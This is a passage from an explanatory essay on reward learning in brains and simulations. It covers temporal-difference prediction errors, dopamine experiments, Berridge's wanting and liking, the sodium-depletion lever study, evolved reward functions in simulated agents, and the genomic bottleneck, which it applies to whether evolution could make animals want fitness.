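$$V(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(t)+\gamma\,r(t+1)+\gamma^2 r(t+2)+\dots\big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its value for each step of delay. If the predictions are right, the value now equals, on average, the reward now plus the discounted value of the next moment. The temporal-difference error measures how far a particular experience departs from this:

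$$\delta = r+\gamma V(\text{next})-V(\text{now})$$

After each step the learner adds a fraction of $\delta$ to $V(\text{now})$. It doesn't have to remember the whole sequence until the juice comes.

Take a trial with two stages, the light coming on and then a wait that ends in juice worth 1. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and let the learner correct each value by half of the error. Both values start at zero. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the value of the moment before it stays at zero. These are the errors:

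| Trial | When the light comes on | From light to wait | When the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| After many trials | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained, but no juice | 0.81 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial, only the juice produces a positive error, which raises the value of the wait to 0.5. On the second trial, reaching the wait also produces a positive error (0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45), which raises the value of the light. By the third trial, the light produces a positive error too. Eventually the value of the wait reaches 1, and the juice no longer produces an error. If the juice then fails to come, the error is 0 − 1 = −1 at the moment it was due.

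### Dopamine and the prediction error

Schultz had recorded single dopamine neurons in monkeys doing tasks much like this one, and the recordings closely matched the pattern. Schultz and colleagues report that before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing rate dropped below its usual level just when the juice was due, more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to mark the time.

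Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons gave each of these responses. They fired the same way for a small piece of apple as for juice, and mostly didn't fire for a puff of air on the hand. So the signal resembles a single number for how much better or worse things are than expected, with no details of what happened.

The theory also explains an older finding called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and an experimenter then plays a sound along with the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so the food produces no prediction error for the rat to learn from.

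Recordings can't establish that dopamine causes the learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested this by creating an artificial error in rats. They gave dopamine neurons a light-sensitive protein, so that laser light through an optical fibre could make the neurons fire. The experiment had three stages:

1. The rats learned that a sound meant they could get sugar water from a port.
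2. The sound and a visual cue came together, followed by the same sugar water. Normally the sound would block learning about the visual cue. As the rats received the sugar, a one-second burst of laser pulses activated their dopamine neurons.
3. The visual cue came alone, with no sugar and no laser.

On the first test trial, the stimulated rats spent more time at the port than two control groups. One control group lacked the gene needed to make the neurons respond to the laser. The other got the same stimulation between trials, so the effect depended on when the dopamine activity occurred. The difference was smaller over all three test trials and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Steinberg and colleagues also checked whether the laser simply made the sugar more attractive. Rats given two equally good flavours didn't come to prefer the one they had drunk during stimulation.

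In a second experiment, water replaced the sugar. The control rats quickly lost interest in the cue, but rats whose dopamine neurons were stimulated as the water arrived kept responding. The next day, without stimulation, they still went to the port sooner than the controls, although they no longer spent more time there.

These results show that a well-timed burst of dopamine activity can cause learning that wouldn't otherwise occur, but not that all learning about rewards needs such a burst or that the burst works by adding to a stored value. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments in which stimulation during learning did not give the cues themselves value. Instead, the rats learned which event followed which. A rat that knows a cue means food can later respond to the cue differently when it's full.

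### Challenges to the simple account

The most direct challenge comes from Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, who propose that animals learn backwards from rewards. When something important happens, the animal looks back through its memory for what came before. Suppose a mouse gets ten drops of sugar water an hour, nine of them after a tone, and the tone sounds thirty times an hour. Looking forward, a tone leads to sugar 30% of the time. Looking back, 90% of the drops had a tone before them. The second figure is easier to learn in a world full of cues, because the mouse needs to do the work only when sugar arrives. It can then recover the first by Bayes' rule:

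$$P(\text{sugar}\mid\text{tone})=P(\text{tone}\mid\text{sugar})\times\frac{\text{rate of sugar}}{\text{rate of tones}}=0.9\times\frac{10}{30}=0.3$$

On this account dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. This usually looks like a prediction error, so Jeong and colleagues designed tests in which the two theories disagree, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum most closely associated with reward learning:

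- Mice with no experience of sugar water received drops at random, one every 12 seconds on average. A prediction error should be largest at first and then shrink a little, as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. In every mouse the response grew. The mice drank eagerly from the start, so they weren't slowly discovering that sugar is good.
- A drop that came sooner than usual should have caused a larger error. The response was larger after a long gap.
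- When a cue stopped leading to sugar, the mice soon stopped licking in anticipation. The dopamine response to the cue remained well above zero long afterwards.
- When the cue still always led to sugar but extra drops came without it, the response to the cue faded faster than when the sugar stopped altogether. Looking forward, the cue was as reliable as ever. Looking back, it now preceded only some of the drops.

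These results count against the textbook version of the theory. How strongly they count against other versions depends on what the animal treats as a separate situation. The standard prediction for the extra drops, for example, assumes a model that ignores the time between trials. The two sides still disagree about a related experiment by Qian and colleagues, which found that extra sugar weakens a cue more when the sugar comes without a cue of its own. Qian and colleagues took this as support for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues in response that mice may treat two cues for the same reward as partly the same cue, which would protect the old association.

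Other evidence supports each side. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that when experimenters stimulate a certain class of neurons in the striatum, dopamine neurons respond roughly to $\gamma$ times the new level of activity minus the old one. This is the subtraction in the temporal-difference formula, and the circuit performs it whatever the animal is learning. On the other hand, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learn from each reward in proportion to the time since the last one. They therefore learn about as much in a day from ten rewards an hour as from a hundred, whereas a standard model that learns a fixed fraction per trial should learn more from the hundred.

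**Errors about actions.** Some dopamine signals aren't about reward at all. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go to a left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. Dopamine at the front of the striatum behaved much like a reward prediction error. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, further back, rose when a mouse turned towards the opposite side of its body and didn't respond to how much reward it got. The tail signal shrank as the mice learned the task, and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced one of the familiar sounds. The proposed explanation is an action prediction error, which can be written in simple form as

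$$\delta_{\text{action}} = 1-P(\text{action taken}\mid\text{situation})$$

where $P$ is the animal's own prediction of what it will do. Learning from this error makes an animal more likely to repeat whatever it did last time in the same situation, whether or not that paid off. When Greenstreet and colleagues stimulated dopamine in the tail as mice made a choice, the mice gradually came to favour that choice. They didn't seek out places where they received the stimulation, so it doesn't seem to have been pleasant.

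A simulated learner with only this signal never learned the task, because it repeated its own random choices. When it also had an ordinary reward signal, it learned faster than with the reward signal alone, and control gradually passed from the reward-based part to the habit. Real mice changed in a similar way. Switching off neurons in the tail had little effect early in training but a large effect once the mice were experts. A practised animal may therefore repeat an action because it has often done it before, even if it no longer expects the reward that started the habit.

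**Several discount factors.** The formula above has one discount factor, $\gamma$. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) trained mice to associate four odours with water after delays from 0.6 to about 9.4 seconds. Some dopamine neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while others responded almost as strongly to the odours for longer delays. The estimated discount factors varied widely across 50 neurons, with a mean of 0.56 per second.

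Neurons with different discount factors together carry information that a single discount factor would lose. A neuron with a discount factor of 0.5 per second gives the same value, 0.5, to one drop of water after one second and to eight drops after four. A neuron with a factor of 0.9 gives them 0.9 and about 5.2. Together, the two neurons' values determine both how much water is coming and when. Masset and colleagues could work out the delay from the recorded neurons' activity. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found that time horizons also differ between regions of the striatum in rats, and are shortest in its outer upper part. These findings extend temporal-difference learning without contradicting it.

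The simple account is right that brief dopamine signals depend on both what happens and what the animal has learned, and that they change what it does later. The claim that dopamine is one number, on one timescale, about reward alone is no longer tenable. It is still unclear whether the learning runs forwards from cues or backwards from rewards. This dispute matters less for the question of where goals come from, because in both theories learning starts from events that the brain treats as important without being taught. Jeong and colleagues' theory requires some stimuli to have innate meaning, just as Schultz's requires a reward $r$.

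### Wanting and liking

In ordinary speech, a reward is something that feels good, that people want, and that makes them repeat what they did. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent decades distinguishing these three properties. He puts "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks because he means specific brain processes, which needn't be conscious.

"Liking" is the pleasure of having something. Berridge measures it from facial reactions, since rats, monkeys and human babies lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. "Wanting", or incentive salience, is the pull of a reward, or of a cue for it, on an animal. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. In the 1970s, Bindra proposed that a cue takes on some of the pull of the reward it predicts. In the 1980s, Toates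 added that this pull depends on the body's current state, so a picture of a meal has more pull before dinner than after it.

An animal can want a reward more or less without liking it any more or less. Berridge and his colleagues used a toxin to destroy almost all the dopamine in rats' forebrains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved next to their food, but they still licked their lips when an experimenter put sugar water into their mouths. Conversely, mutant mice with unusually high dopamine levels ran faster to a sweet treat without showing more signs of pleasure when they ate it. Berridge concludes that dopamine mainly causes "wanting", and that "liking" depends on other chemicals, such as the brain's own opioids, acting in much smaller areas.

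A mouse that presses a lever to activate its own dopamine neurons isn't necessarily enjoying itself. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* notes that some mice keep pressing even when each press also shocks their feet.

Berridge's view and the prediction-error view partly describe effects at different times. A burst of dopamine might change the connections an animal uses tomorrow and also make the cue in front of it more attractive now. Schultz and colleagues themselves suggested that the signal could both train predictions and influence which actions the animal chooses. The two views conflict over where the cue's attraction comes from. In a simple temporal-difference model, it is set by the rewards that have followed the cue so far. Berridge maintains that the brain recalculates the attraction each time the cue appears, using what it has learned and the body's current state.

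### The salt experiment

Salt is a good test because its taste can change from horrible to delicious. A well-fed rat rejects very salty water, but a rat short of sodium seeks it out and drinks it. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* notes that this happens even in rats that have never been short of sodium before.

Mike Robinson and Berridge used this in an experiment published in 2013 as *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. Each rat had a thin tube that carried liquid into its mouth. One metal lever slid out of the wall before the tube delivered a solution much saltier than seawater, and a different lever came out before sugar water. The liquid came whatever the rat did. The rats learned to approach the sugar lever and nibble it, but they turned away from the salt lever and stayed away.

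The experimenters then gave the rats injections that made their bodies lose sodium, which the rats had never experienced. When the levers next appeared, no liquid followed, so the rats could not find out that salt now tasted good. They had only ever found intense saltiness disgusting, yet from the first presentations they went to the salt lever, jumped on it and gnawed it, much as they did with the sugar lever. Brain tissue from the sodium-depleted rats also showed raised activity in the region of the dopamine neurons, in the nucleus accumbens and in part of the frontal cortex.

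The result fits earlier work with flavours. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, rats that had tasted salt mixed with something sour or bitter later drank the sour or bitter liquid on its own when their sodium was low. Here too, the rats had not previously tasted salt while low on sodium.

A single stored value can't explain this. If the salty taste has a reward of −1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the salt lever has a value of −0.9 after training. That value can change only through new errors, and the rat had none before the test, so it should avoid the lever until it tastes salt in its new condition. Multiplying the stored value by a general level of motivation doesn't help, because a negative number times a positive one is still negative. Storing a separate value for each bodily state doesn't help either, because the rat had never been short of sodium and so had no experience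 from which to learn the lever's value in that state.

An explanation needs two parts. The rat must have learned what the lever leads to, a salty taste, and not only how good or bad it was. And the brain must be able to evaluate a *predicted* taste by the body's present needs:

$$V(\text{cue},H)=\sum_o P(o\mid\text{cue})\;r(o,H)$$

Here $o$ stands for an outcome, such as salt in the mouth, and $H$ for the state of the body.

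Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a natural form for $r$ in 2014, in their theory of homeostatic reinforcement learning. The body has a best level $H^*$ for each thing it needs, and a drive $D$ that grows with the distance from that level. Reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces the drive. In a simple version, with $D(H)=(H^*-H)^2$ and an outcome that adds an amount $k$,

$$r = D(H)-D(H+k)$$

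Suppose the best sodium level is 10 units and a mouthful of brine adds 2. For a rat at 10, the drive rises from 0 to 4, so the reward is −4. For a rat at 5, the drive falls from 25 to 9, so the reward is +16. The rat knows the same things about the lever in both cases, but the lever's value changes from −4 to +16 as soon as the rat needs sodium.

The experiment doesn't show which neurons do this. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that dopamine neurons respond to salt differently depending on how much sodium the body has, as the theory suggests. But rats still sought salt after a drug had blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, so dopamine there can't be the whole mechanism of "wanting" salt.

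Sodium may also be a special case. Rats short of thiamine, a B vitamin, don't have an innate taste for it. They learn to avoid the diet that made them ill and to prefer one that makes them better. Still, the salt experiment shows that the brain can immediately revalue a cue for at least one need that evolution has built in, which is enough to refute the idea that all desires are stored averages of past reward.

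### A learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

Steven Byrnes explains the salt result as part of a general theory of the brain, on which his comparison of the genome to an AI developer's code also depends. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he describes his two-part division of the brain more fully. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. Byrnes thinks it starts life with nothing useful in it, like an untrained neural network, although the genes determine its general wiring and learning rules. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. In his view, the genes specify its circuits in detail, and it produces innate reactions and calculates rewards.

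The two subsystems have to communicate, because the steering subsystem can't recognize a lever. Byrnes suggests that parts of the learning subsystem learn to forecast signals that the steering subsystem already uses, such as the taste of salt. When a rat sees the lever and thinks of going to it, these circuits forecast salt. The steering subsystem combines that forecast with its own measure of the body's sodium to rate the idea as good or bad. This is the two-part explanation above, with a proposed location in the brain for each part.

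Some of the best evidence for the division comes from animals without a cortex. Rats that had their cortex removed soon after birth still eat, drink, groom, play and mate, though less skilfully. In 1978, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren showed that rats whose brainstem was disconnected from the forebrain still made the normal facial reactions to sweet and bitter tastes. But these rats didn't look for food and ate only what someone put in their mouths. This is roughly what Byrnes would expect if the brainstem holds the innate reactions and the rest of the brain learns how to get things.

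Evidence also suggests that the cortex can learn many kinds of content. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The cortex there developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as visual cortex does, although the cells were arranged in a less orderly way. The experiment supports the idea that the cortex is a general-purpose learner, but the disorder suggests that each area is also partly prepared for its usual job.

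Other findings suggest that some innate reactions depend on brain areas where Byrnes expects only learning. Cory Root and his colleagues reported in 2014 that mice avoid the smell of a fox without any training, but that this reaction disappears when the connections from the brain's relay for smell to the cortical amygdala are silenced. Byrnes lists the amygdala as a learning structure. Greenstreet and colleagues likewise mention evidence that dopamine in the tail of the striatum helps to maintain innate aversions. Byrnes could move such circuits to the steering side, since his argument doesn't depend on the exact anatomical border. But if critics find many of them and he moves each one, his theory will amount to little more than the claim that some circuits are innate and others learn.

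Byrnes distinguishes his two subsystems by whether they learn from scratch, and both have ancestors in early vertebrates. He also rejects MacLean's triune brain theory, which his division can resemble if the hypothalamus and brainstem are seen as an older animal brain beneath the rest.

If the hypothesis is right, genes influence a person's adult goals mostly from outside the learner, through rewards, innate reactions and learning rules, which is the role he matches to the developer's code in AI. To the extent that it's wrong, genes also put ready-made preferences into the learner itself, and the human case is worse evidence about what reward and experience alone can produce. The animals without a cortex and the salt-starved rats are strong evidence for detailed innate machinery in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The claim that the rest of the brain starts out empty has much weaker support,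 and the fox odour result counts directly against its strictest form.

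## What kinds of reward can evolution build into a brain?

If genes shape an animal's goals mostly through its rewards, those goals depend on which rewards natural selection could build. Animals have rewards for sugar, water and sex, but no one has found a reward for having great-grandchildren. One explanation is that an animal would learn almost nothing from a reward for descendants. Another is that genes have no easy way to define such a reward.

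### Why the rewards are for nearby events

An animal could do without rewards if its genes specified a fixed response to every situation. Fixed responses work from birth without learning, but they suit only the parts of the world that stay the same from one generation to the next. Every mouse needs water, for example, but its genes can't encode where the stream near its nest is. An animal can learn such facts, but learning takes time and involves mistakes, so it is most useful to animals that live fairly long in places that vary.

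A learner needs feedback, and offspring provide very little of it. A mouse gives birth about three weeks after mating. Masset and colleagues estimated an average discount factor of 0.56 per second for dopamine neurons. At that rate, a reward one minute away is worth less than a trillionth of the same reward now. Even a brain with a much longer horizon would have to work out which actions over those three weeks led to the litter. Temporal-difference learning can pass value back to earlier events, but only over many repetitions, and each repetition would require another litter. A Pacific salmon breeds once and then dies, so it could never learn from a reward for offspring.

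The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares this to running a business when the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner gets one bit of information about millions or billions of decisions. An animal also can't respond to some events that matter for its fitness, such as the births of distant descendants, because they happen after it dies. Selection can respond to them because it works on populations over many generations.

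Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, adds that an animal must perform several unrewarded actions correctly before it has any young, and it is unlikely to do them all by chance. The simulated creatures in that paper get a reward for reproducing, but their young appear the moment two parents touch, so the reward is for an immediate event, much like sex.

An animal's senses supply information all the time. *Learning and evolution* points out that this information is only a very indirect measure of how well the animal is doing, and suggests that evolution can turn some of it into reinforcement signals the animal generates for itself. A sweet taste is one such signal.

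### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put the idea into a definition. Take a learner $A$, a set $R_A$ of reward functions it could have, and a range of environments $\mathcal{E}$ it might be born into. Let the learner live out its life in one of them with reward function $r$, which produces a history $h$. A fitness function $F$ then scores the history. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest expected score:

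$$r_A^{*}=\arg\max_{r\in R_A}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim\mathcal{E}}\big[F(h)\big],\qquad h = \text{the life of } A \text{ in } E \text{ with reward } r$$

The learner learns from $r$ alone, and $F$ is used only to choose between reward functions. The definition doesn't require $r$ to resemble $F$.

To see what such rewards look like, Singh and colleagues built a simulated world of 36 squares and put boxes in two corners, which were chosen at random for each life. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat during that step because the food escapes once the box is fully open. An open box has a one in ten chance of closing at each step. Each meal adds one to the agent's fitness and relieves its hunger for one step. The agents used Q-learning, a relative of temporal-difference learning that estimates the value of every action in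 every situation.

In the more revealing version a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes held no food for the first 10,000. The search covered about 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and on the state of the two boxes. This one gave the highest fitness:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Not hungry, both boxes open | 0.5 |
| Not hungry, one box open | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 |
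| Hungry, anything else | −0.05 |

During the first half of life the agent is always hungry, so only the last two rows apply. Only opening a box makes its situation slightly less bad, so it learns to open boxes even though it has never got food from one. When food arrived at step 10,000, these agents immediately collected it at close to their full rate. Agents with the best reward based only on food had received the same reward at every step until then, whatever they did, so they had to start learning about boxes at that point.

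Someone watching the first half would probably say that the agent was curious about boxes, or playing. Psychologists call doing something for its own sake intrinsic motivation. The agent hadn't learned this interest by associating boxes with meals, since there had been no meals. The search had built the interest into the reward function because it led to more meals later.

The size of such a reward matters too. In a companion experiment, food was in one corner and water in another. Only eating counted towards fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The best of 3,240 reward functions made being hungry and thirsty slightly worse (−0.05) than being hungry alone (−0.01). Every function that beat the best food-only reward penalized thirst, and fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04. Some functions rewarded not being thirsty so strongly that agents drank plenty but ate too little.

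In both cases, a search that correctly selected for fitness alone produced a reward that differed from fitness. This gap depends on the learner being limited. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, makes the general point that a well-chosen internal reward can partly make up for an artificial agent's limitations. For a perfect planner with full knowledge of its world, no reward would work better than fitness itself. Given unlimited time in an unchanging world, a Q-learner would also find the best behaviour for a food-only reward, but these agents died before they could.

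In their experiments, Singh and colleagues let the reward function depend directly on whether a box was half-open, but a real animal would need some circuit to detect that.

### Populations that evolve their own rewards

Singh and colleagues tested every reward function in a grid of candidates, which shows what selection would favour if evolution could reach it. Other researchers have searched for reward functions by evolving populations.

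In the classic study, *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether animals could learn with natural selection as the only outside feedback. Melanie Mitchell describes the design in her 1996 textbook *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*. Simulated creatures moved around a world with plants to eat and predators to avoid. Each had two small neural networks, whose starting weights came from its genome. One network rated the creature's situation and stayed fixed for life, which made it an inherited reward function. The other chose actions and learned to repeat those that improved the rating.

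Populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest. More surprisingly, learning without evolution did better than evolution without learning, even though the learning-only creatures inherited random ratings. Ackley and Littman suggested that this was because a good rating is easier to find than good behaviour. "Food nearby is good" is one simple rule, but the movements needed to reach the food change with the layout.

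In one long-lived population, the genes for rating food at first stayed nearly constant while the genes for food-related actions varied, as one would expect if the creatures depended on learning to approach food. Later the pattern reversed, because approaching food had become innate and mutations could alter the food ratings without doing much harm. So selection maintains a reward only as long as the animal still needs to learn from it.

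*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a more recent simulation, with no central measure of fitness. Agents die of hunger or old age, and those that keep up their energy have more children. The children inherit slightly mutated reward functions and learn by reinforcement learning. Starting from random rewards, populations evolved a positive reward for food. The reward for movement became either slightly negative, which makes sense when moving uses energy, or strongly positive, which led agents to move more than was good for their foraging. Selection can evidently leave a population with a reward that isn't the best one available.

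Bailey's simulation tests what happens when an established reward turns harmful. The creatures, called Ents, get a reward of 0.3 per unit of food, 1 for each child, and −1 for dying early. They also get 0.3 for each useless coin they pick up. At 10 coins every ten seconds, the coin reward did no harm. At a constant 50 or more, every population died out because the Ents spent their time on coins instead of eating and breeding.

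Bailey then increased the supply steadily, to about 107 coins per ten seconds at the halfway point of the longest runs, or to 150 in a faster version. The populations differed in what could change:

| What could change | Survived, slower rise | Survived, faster rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Genes for the body | 0% | 0% |
| Learned behaviour | 0% | 0% |
| Learned behaviour and genes for the body | 0% | 0% |
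| Learned behaviour and rewards | 80% | 83% |
| All of these | 75% | 0% |

Each case had 10 or 12 runs. Learning alone kept populations alive about 50% longer, but the Ents were learning to pursue a reward that was killing them. Where rewards could change, the survivors' reward for a coin fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04, and they left many coins on the ground.

An Ent mother compares what she has earned from each source with the normal amount for her age, which she inherited. If she has earned more than that from coins, her child gets a slightly higher reward for coins, and if less, a lower one. This is closer to parents passing on their tastes than to genetic inheritance, so it isn't natural selection on reward genes. Bailey's mutating genes controlled things like body size and lifespan, so the rows without reward updating don't show that mutation would have failed to fix the rewards.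 Still, the update rule contains no information about survival, and a mother with a strong taste for coins passes on a stronger one. Bailey's explanation for the fall is that such mothers had fewer children, which is selection.

When Bailey turned the coins into "vitamins" that gave energy and made reproduction more likely, the reward for them rose to its maximum of 1, and the reward for ordinary food dropped well below its starting value. In time, 75% of populations lost their reward for poison when it was weak and increased slowly, but none did when it was strong and increased quickly.

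The bottom row also had an odd result. In the slower version, surviving populations evolved small bodies and short lives, grew to very large numbers, and by the end collected nearly all the coins again. Individual Ents had kept some interest in coins, and their bodies had changed so that the population could survive despite it.

### A searched reward meets a shortcut

These simulations either test the reward in the same kind of world that shaped it or give it many generations to adapt. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) froze rewards that a search had selected, then moved the learner to a new environment.

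The agents again live in small grid worlds, where they have to find keys and open doors. Besides the reward for completing the task, each agent has four needs, for new views, for picking things up, for dropping them, and for opening or closing doors and boxes. The level $h_k$ of a need rises over time at some rate and falls when the event happens. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, reward is the reduction in a total drive:

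$$V(h)=\sum_k w_k h_k^2$$

Each need has a weight, an amount of relief and a refill rate, so twelve numbers describe a complete set of innate drives. Metoyer searched for good ones in two ways. One was CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also adapts the shape of the cloud it samples from. The other drew 120 candidates at random. Both used the same two training tasks, and Metoyer published the plan and the tests before running the search. The score is the average success rate over the whole course of training, so it rewards learning quickly:

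| Source of the extra reward | Key and door (searched on) | Unlock and pick up (searched on) | Key corridor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Novelty | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Designed by hand | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

The searched drives transferred partially to a task that had played no part in choosing them. The CMA-ES reward clearly beat the random one there, though the two were about equally good on the training tasks. With the CMA-ES reward, 4 of 20 agents solved the new task by the end, compared with all 20 with the hand-designed reward. The hand-designed reward had an advantage because it was restricted to the events that matter in this task, picking up the key and opening the locked door. Metoyer suggests that the searched reward is given for the first door an agent opens, which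 may be the wrong one, and not for opening the right one afterward. Nobody has tested that explanation, and all the evidence for transfer comes from this one task.

Metoyer next retrained agents on the key-and-door task with an extra action that reset all four needs to zero. The average score dropped from 0.829 to 0.136, lower than agents scored with no extra reward. Needs start each episode at 0.5, and resetting them all on the first step immediately gives the agent a total reward of 0.64. Three of the needs never rise again under the CMA-ES reward, so after that the key and the door can't give any more of it. Late in training, agents used the reset on 7.9% of steps, less often than if they had chosen among their seven actions at random, so they weren't using it compulsively. They seem mainly to have lost the guidance that the drives had provided.

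No candidate in the search had encountered the button, so the search could not select for drives that would withstand it. Likewise, our ancestors had no cheap chocolate, so evolution could not select for resistance to it. But twelve numbers in a toy world are weak evidence about how badly evolved rewards fail in general, and Bailey's populations show that further selection can sometimes repair them.

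### How much fits into a genome

All of these simulations give the learner a list of rewardable events. A genome has to supply the detectors as well, with limited space. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). His calculation starts from the number of bits it would take to list every connection in a brain. Naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes $\log_2 10^{11}\approx 37$ bits, and a human brain has at least $10^{14}$ synapses. Each letter of DNA holds two bits. Doing the same sum for the worm *C. elegans* gives a useful contrast:

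| | Neurons | Synapses | Bits to list the synapses | Bits in the genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | about 7,000 | about 60,000 | 200 million |
| Human | about $10^{11}$ | about $10^{14}$ | $3.7\times10^{15}$ | $6\times10^{9}$ |

The worm's genome is large enough to list its wiring thousands of times over, and individual worms do have nearly the same wiring. The human genome is about 600,000 times too small to list the brain's connections, even if it contained nothing else. It can hold rules for growing a brain, such as "cells of this type connect to cells of that type", but not a list of every connection.

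Rules can still achieve a lot, however. In *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Koulakov and Zador gave every unit in a neural network a label, and trained a much smaller network to take two labels and output the strength of the connection between them. The small network represents the genome. It could be several orders of magnitude smaller than the full list of weights, yet the large network it produced sometimes performed nearly as well before any training as a fully trained one. On harder problems, networks produced this way also adapted better to new tasks. Joachim Pedersen and Sebastian Risi found something similar in 2021 with evolved learning rules. When they made connections share rules, cutting the number of evolved parameters from 61,440 to 1,920, their agents coped better with changed conditions.

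So the genome is too small to specify what an adult knows, but it has plenty of room for innate skills. It also has room for innate desires, because a detector for one kind of event might need only a few thousand neurons. If the genome can't build in a desire for descendants, lack of space isn't the only reason.

### Can genes refer to something the brain has yet to learn?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, gave a different reason in *Human Values & Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome* (2022). One example is the fear of death. An adult's concept of death is in the learned part of the brain, and its exact location depends on that person's experience and on accidents of development. Researchers struggle to find a particular concept inside an artificial network even when they can read every weight. Locating one through the genome would be harder still, because the genome specifies circuits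 before the concept exists. Turner concludes that genes can't contain a circuit that recognises thoughts of death and responds with fear. Any regular attitudes people have to such things must come about indirectly, through learning from rewards that genes can define in terms of the senses and the state of the body.

If that holds for death, it holds more strongly for inclusive fitness, which most people never think about.

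Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that twin studies find many values, including political and religious ones, to be partly heritable. This doesn't contradict Turner, because genes that make someone more easily frightened, or more rewarded by company, could make political attitudes partly heritable even if the brain has no circuit for politics.

A better reply is that genes don't need to locate a concept in the brain if they can cause it to be learned in a part they have already wired up. Imprinting in chicks works something like this. A newly hatched chick soon learns to recognise its mother and follows her everywhere. Its genes can't specify what she looks like, and with no hen around, the chick will imprint on a rotating red box.

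Chicks do start with preferences, however. Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn found in the 1980s that chicks with no experience of any hen came to prefer a stuffed fowl to a box, and that this preference depended on the shape of the head and neck. The preference is crude, since the head of a duck or even a polecat was enough to trigger it. Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues (2005) hatched chicks in the dark and showed them moving dots of light. The chicks approached dots that moved like a walking hen or like a walking cat.

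The innate preference and the learned one depend on different brain tissue. Damage to one region of the forebrain removes a chick's preference for the object it has imprinted on but not its attraction to hen-like shapes. The usual account is that the innate detector keeps the chick looking at its mother while a second system learns her individual appearance. This second system can learn to recognise objects in ways that go well beyond the detector. Justin Wood (2013) raised chicks in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one shown from a narrow range of angles, and they still recognised it from new ones. Chicks will also work for such sights, as Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese showed in the late 1960s when day-old chicks and ducklings learned to press a pedal that turned on a flashing light.

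Byrnes also treats imprinting as a case where a simple circuit in the steering subsystem trains a much better recogniser in the learning subsystem. This training creates a working connection between the genes and the concept "my mother", even though that concept is learned and has no fixed location in the brain.

Turner's argument holds in a narrower form. The method needs a crude sign that genes can define and that nearly always goes with the right thing during learning. A mother has such a sign, since she is the large moving animal with a head that is there when the chick hatches. Sexual partners and helpless young probably have one too. Inclusive fitness does not, because it has no look, sound or smell, and two acts that affect it equally may have nothing else in common. Even where the method works, the chick attaches to whatever set off the detector, which might be a box.

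### What this means for a search that sets the weights itself

Natural selection seems to have failed to make animals want fitness for three reasons, each of which would probably have been enough on its own. Offspring arrive too late to serve as a reward that an animal can learn from, so even a search that selected only for fitness would favor other rewards. The genome can't encode an adult's knowledge, and it can't define fitness in terms that a newborn's brain could detect.

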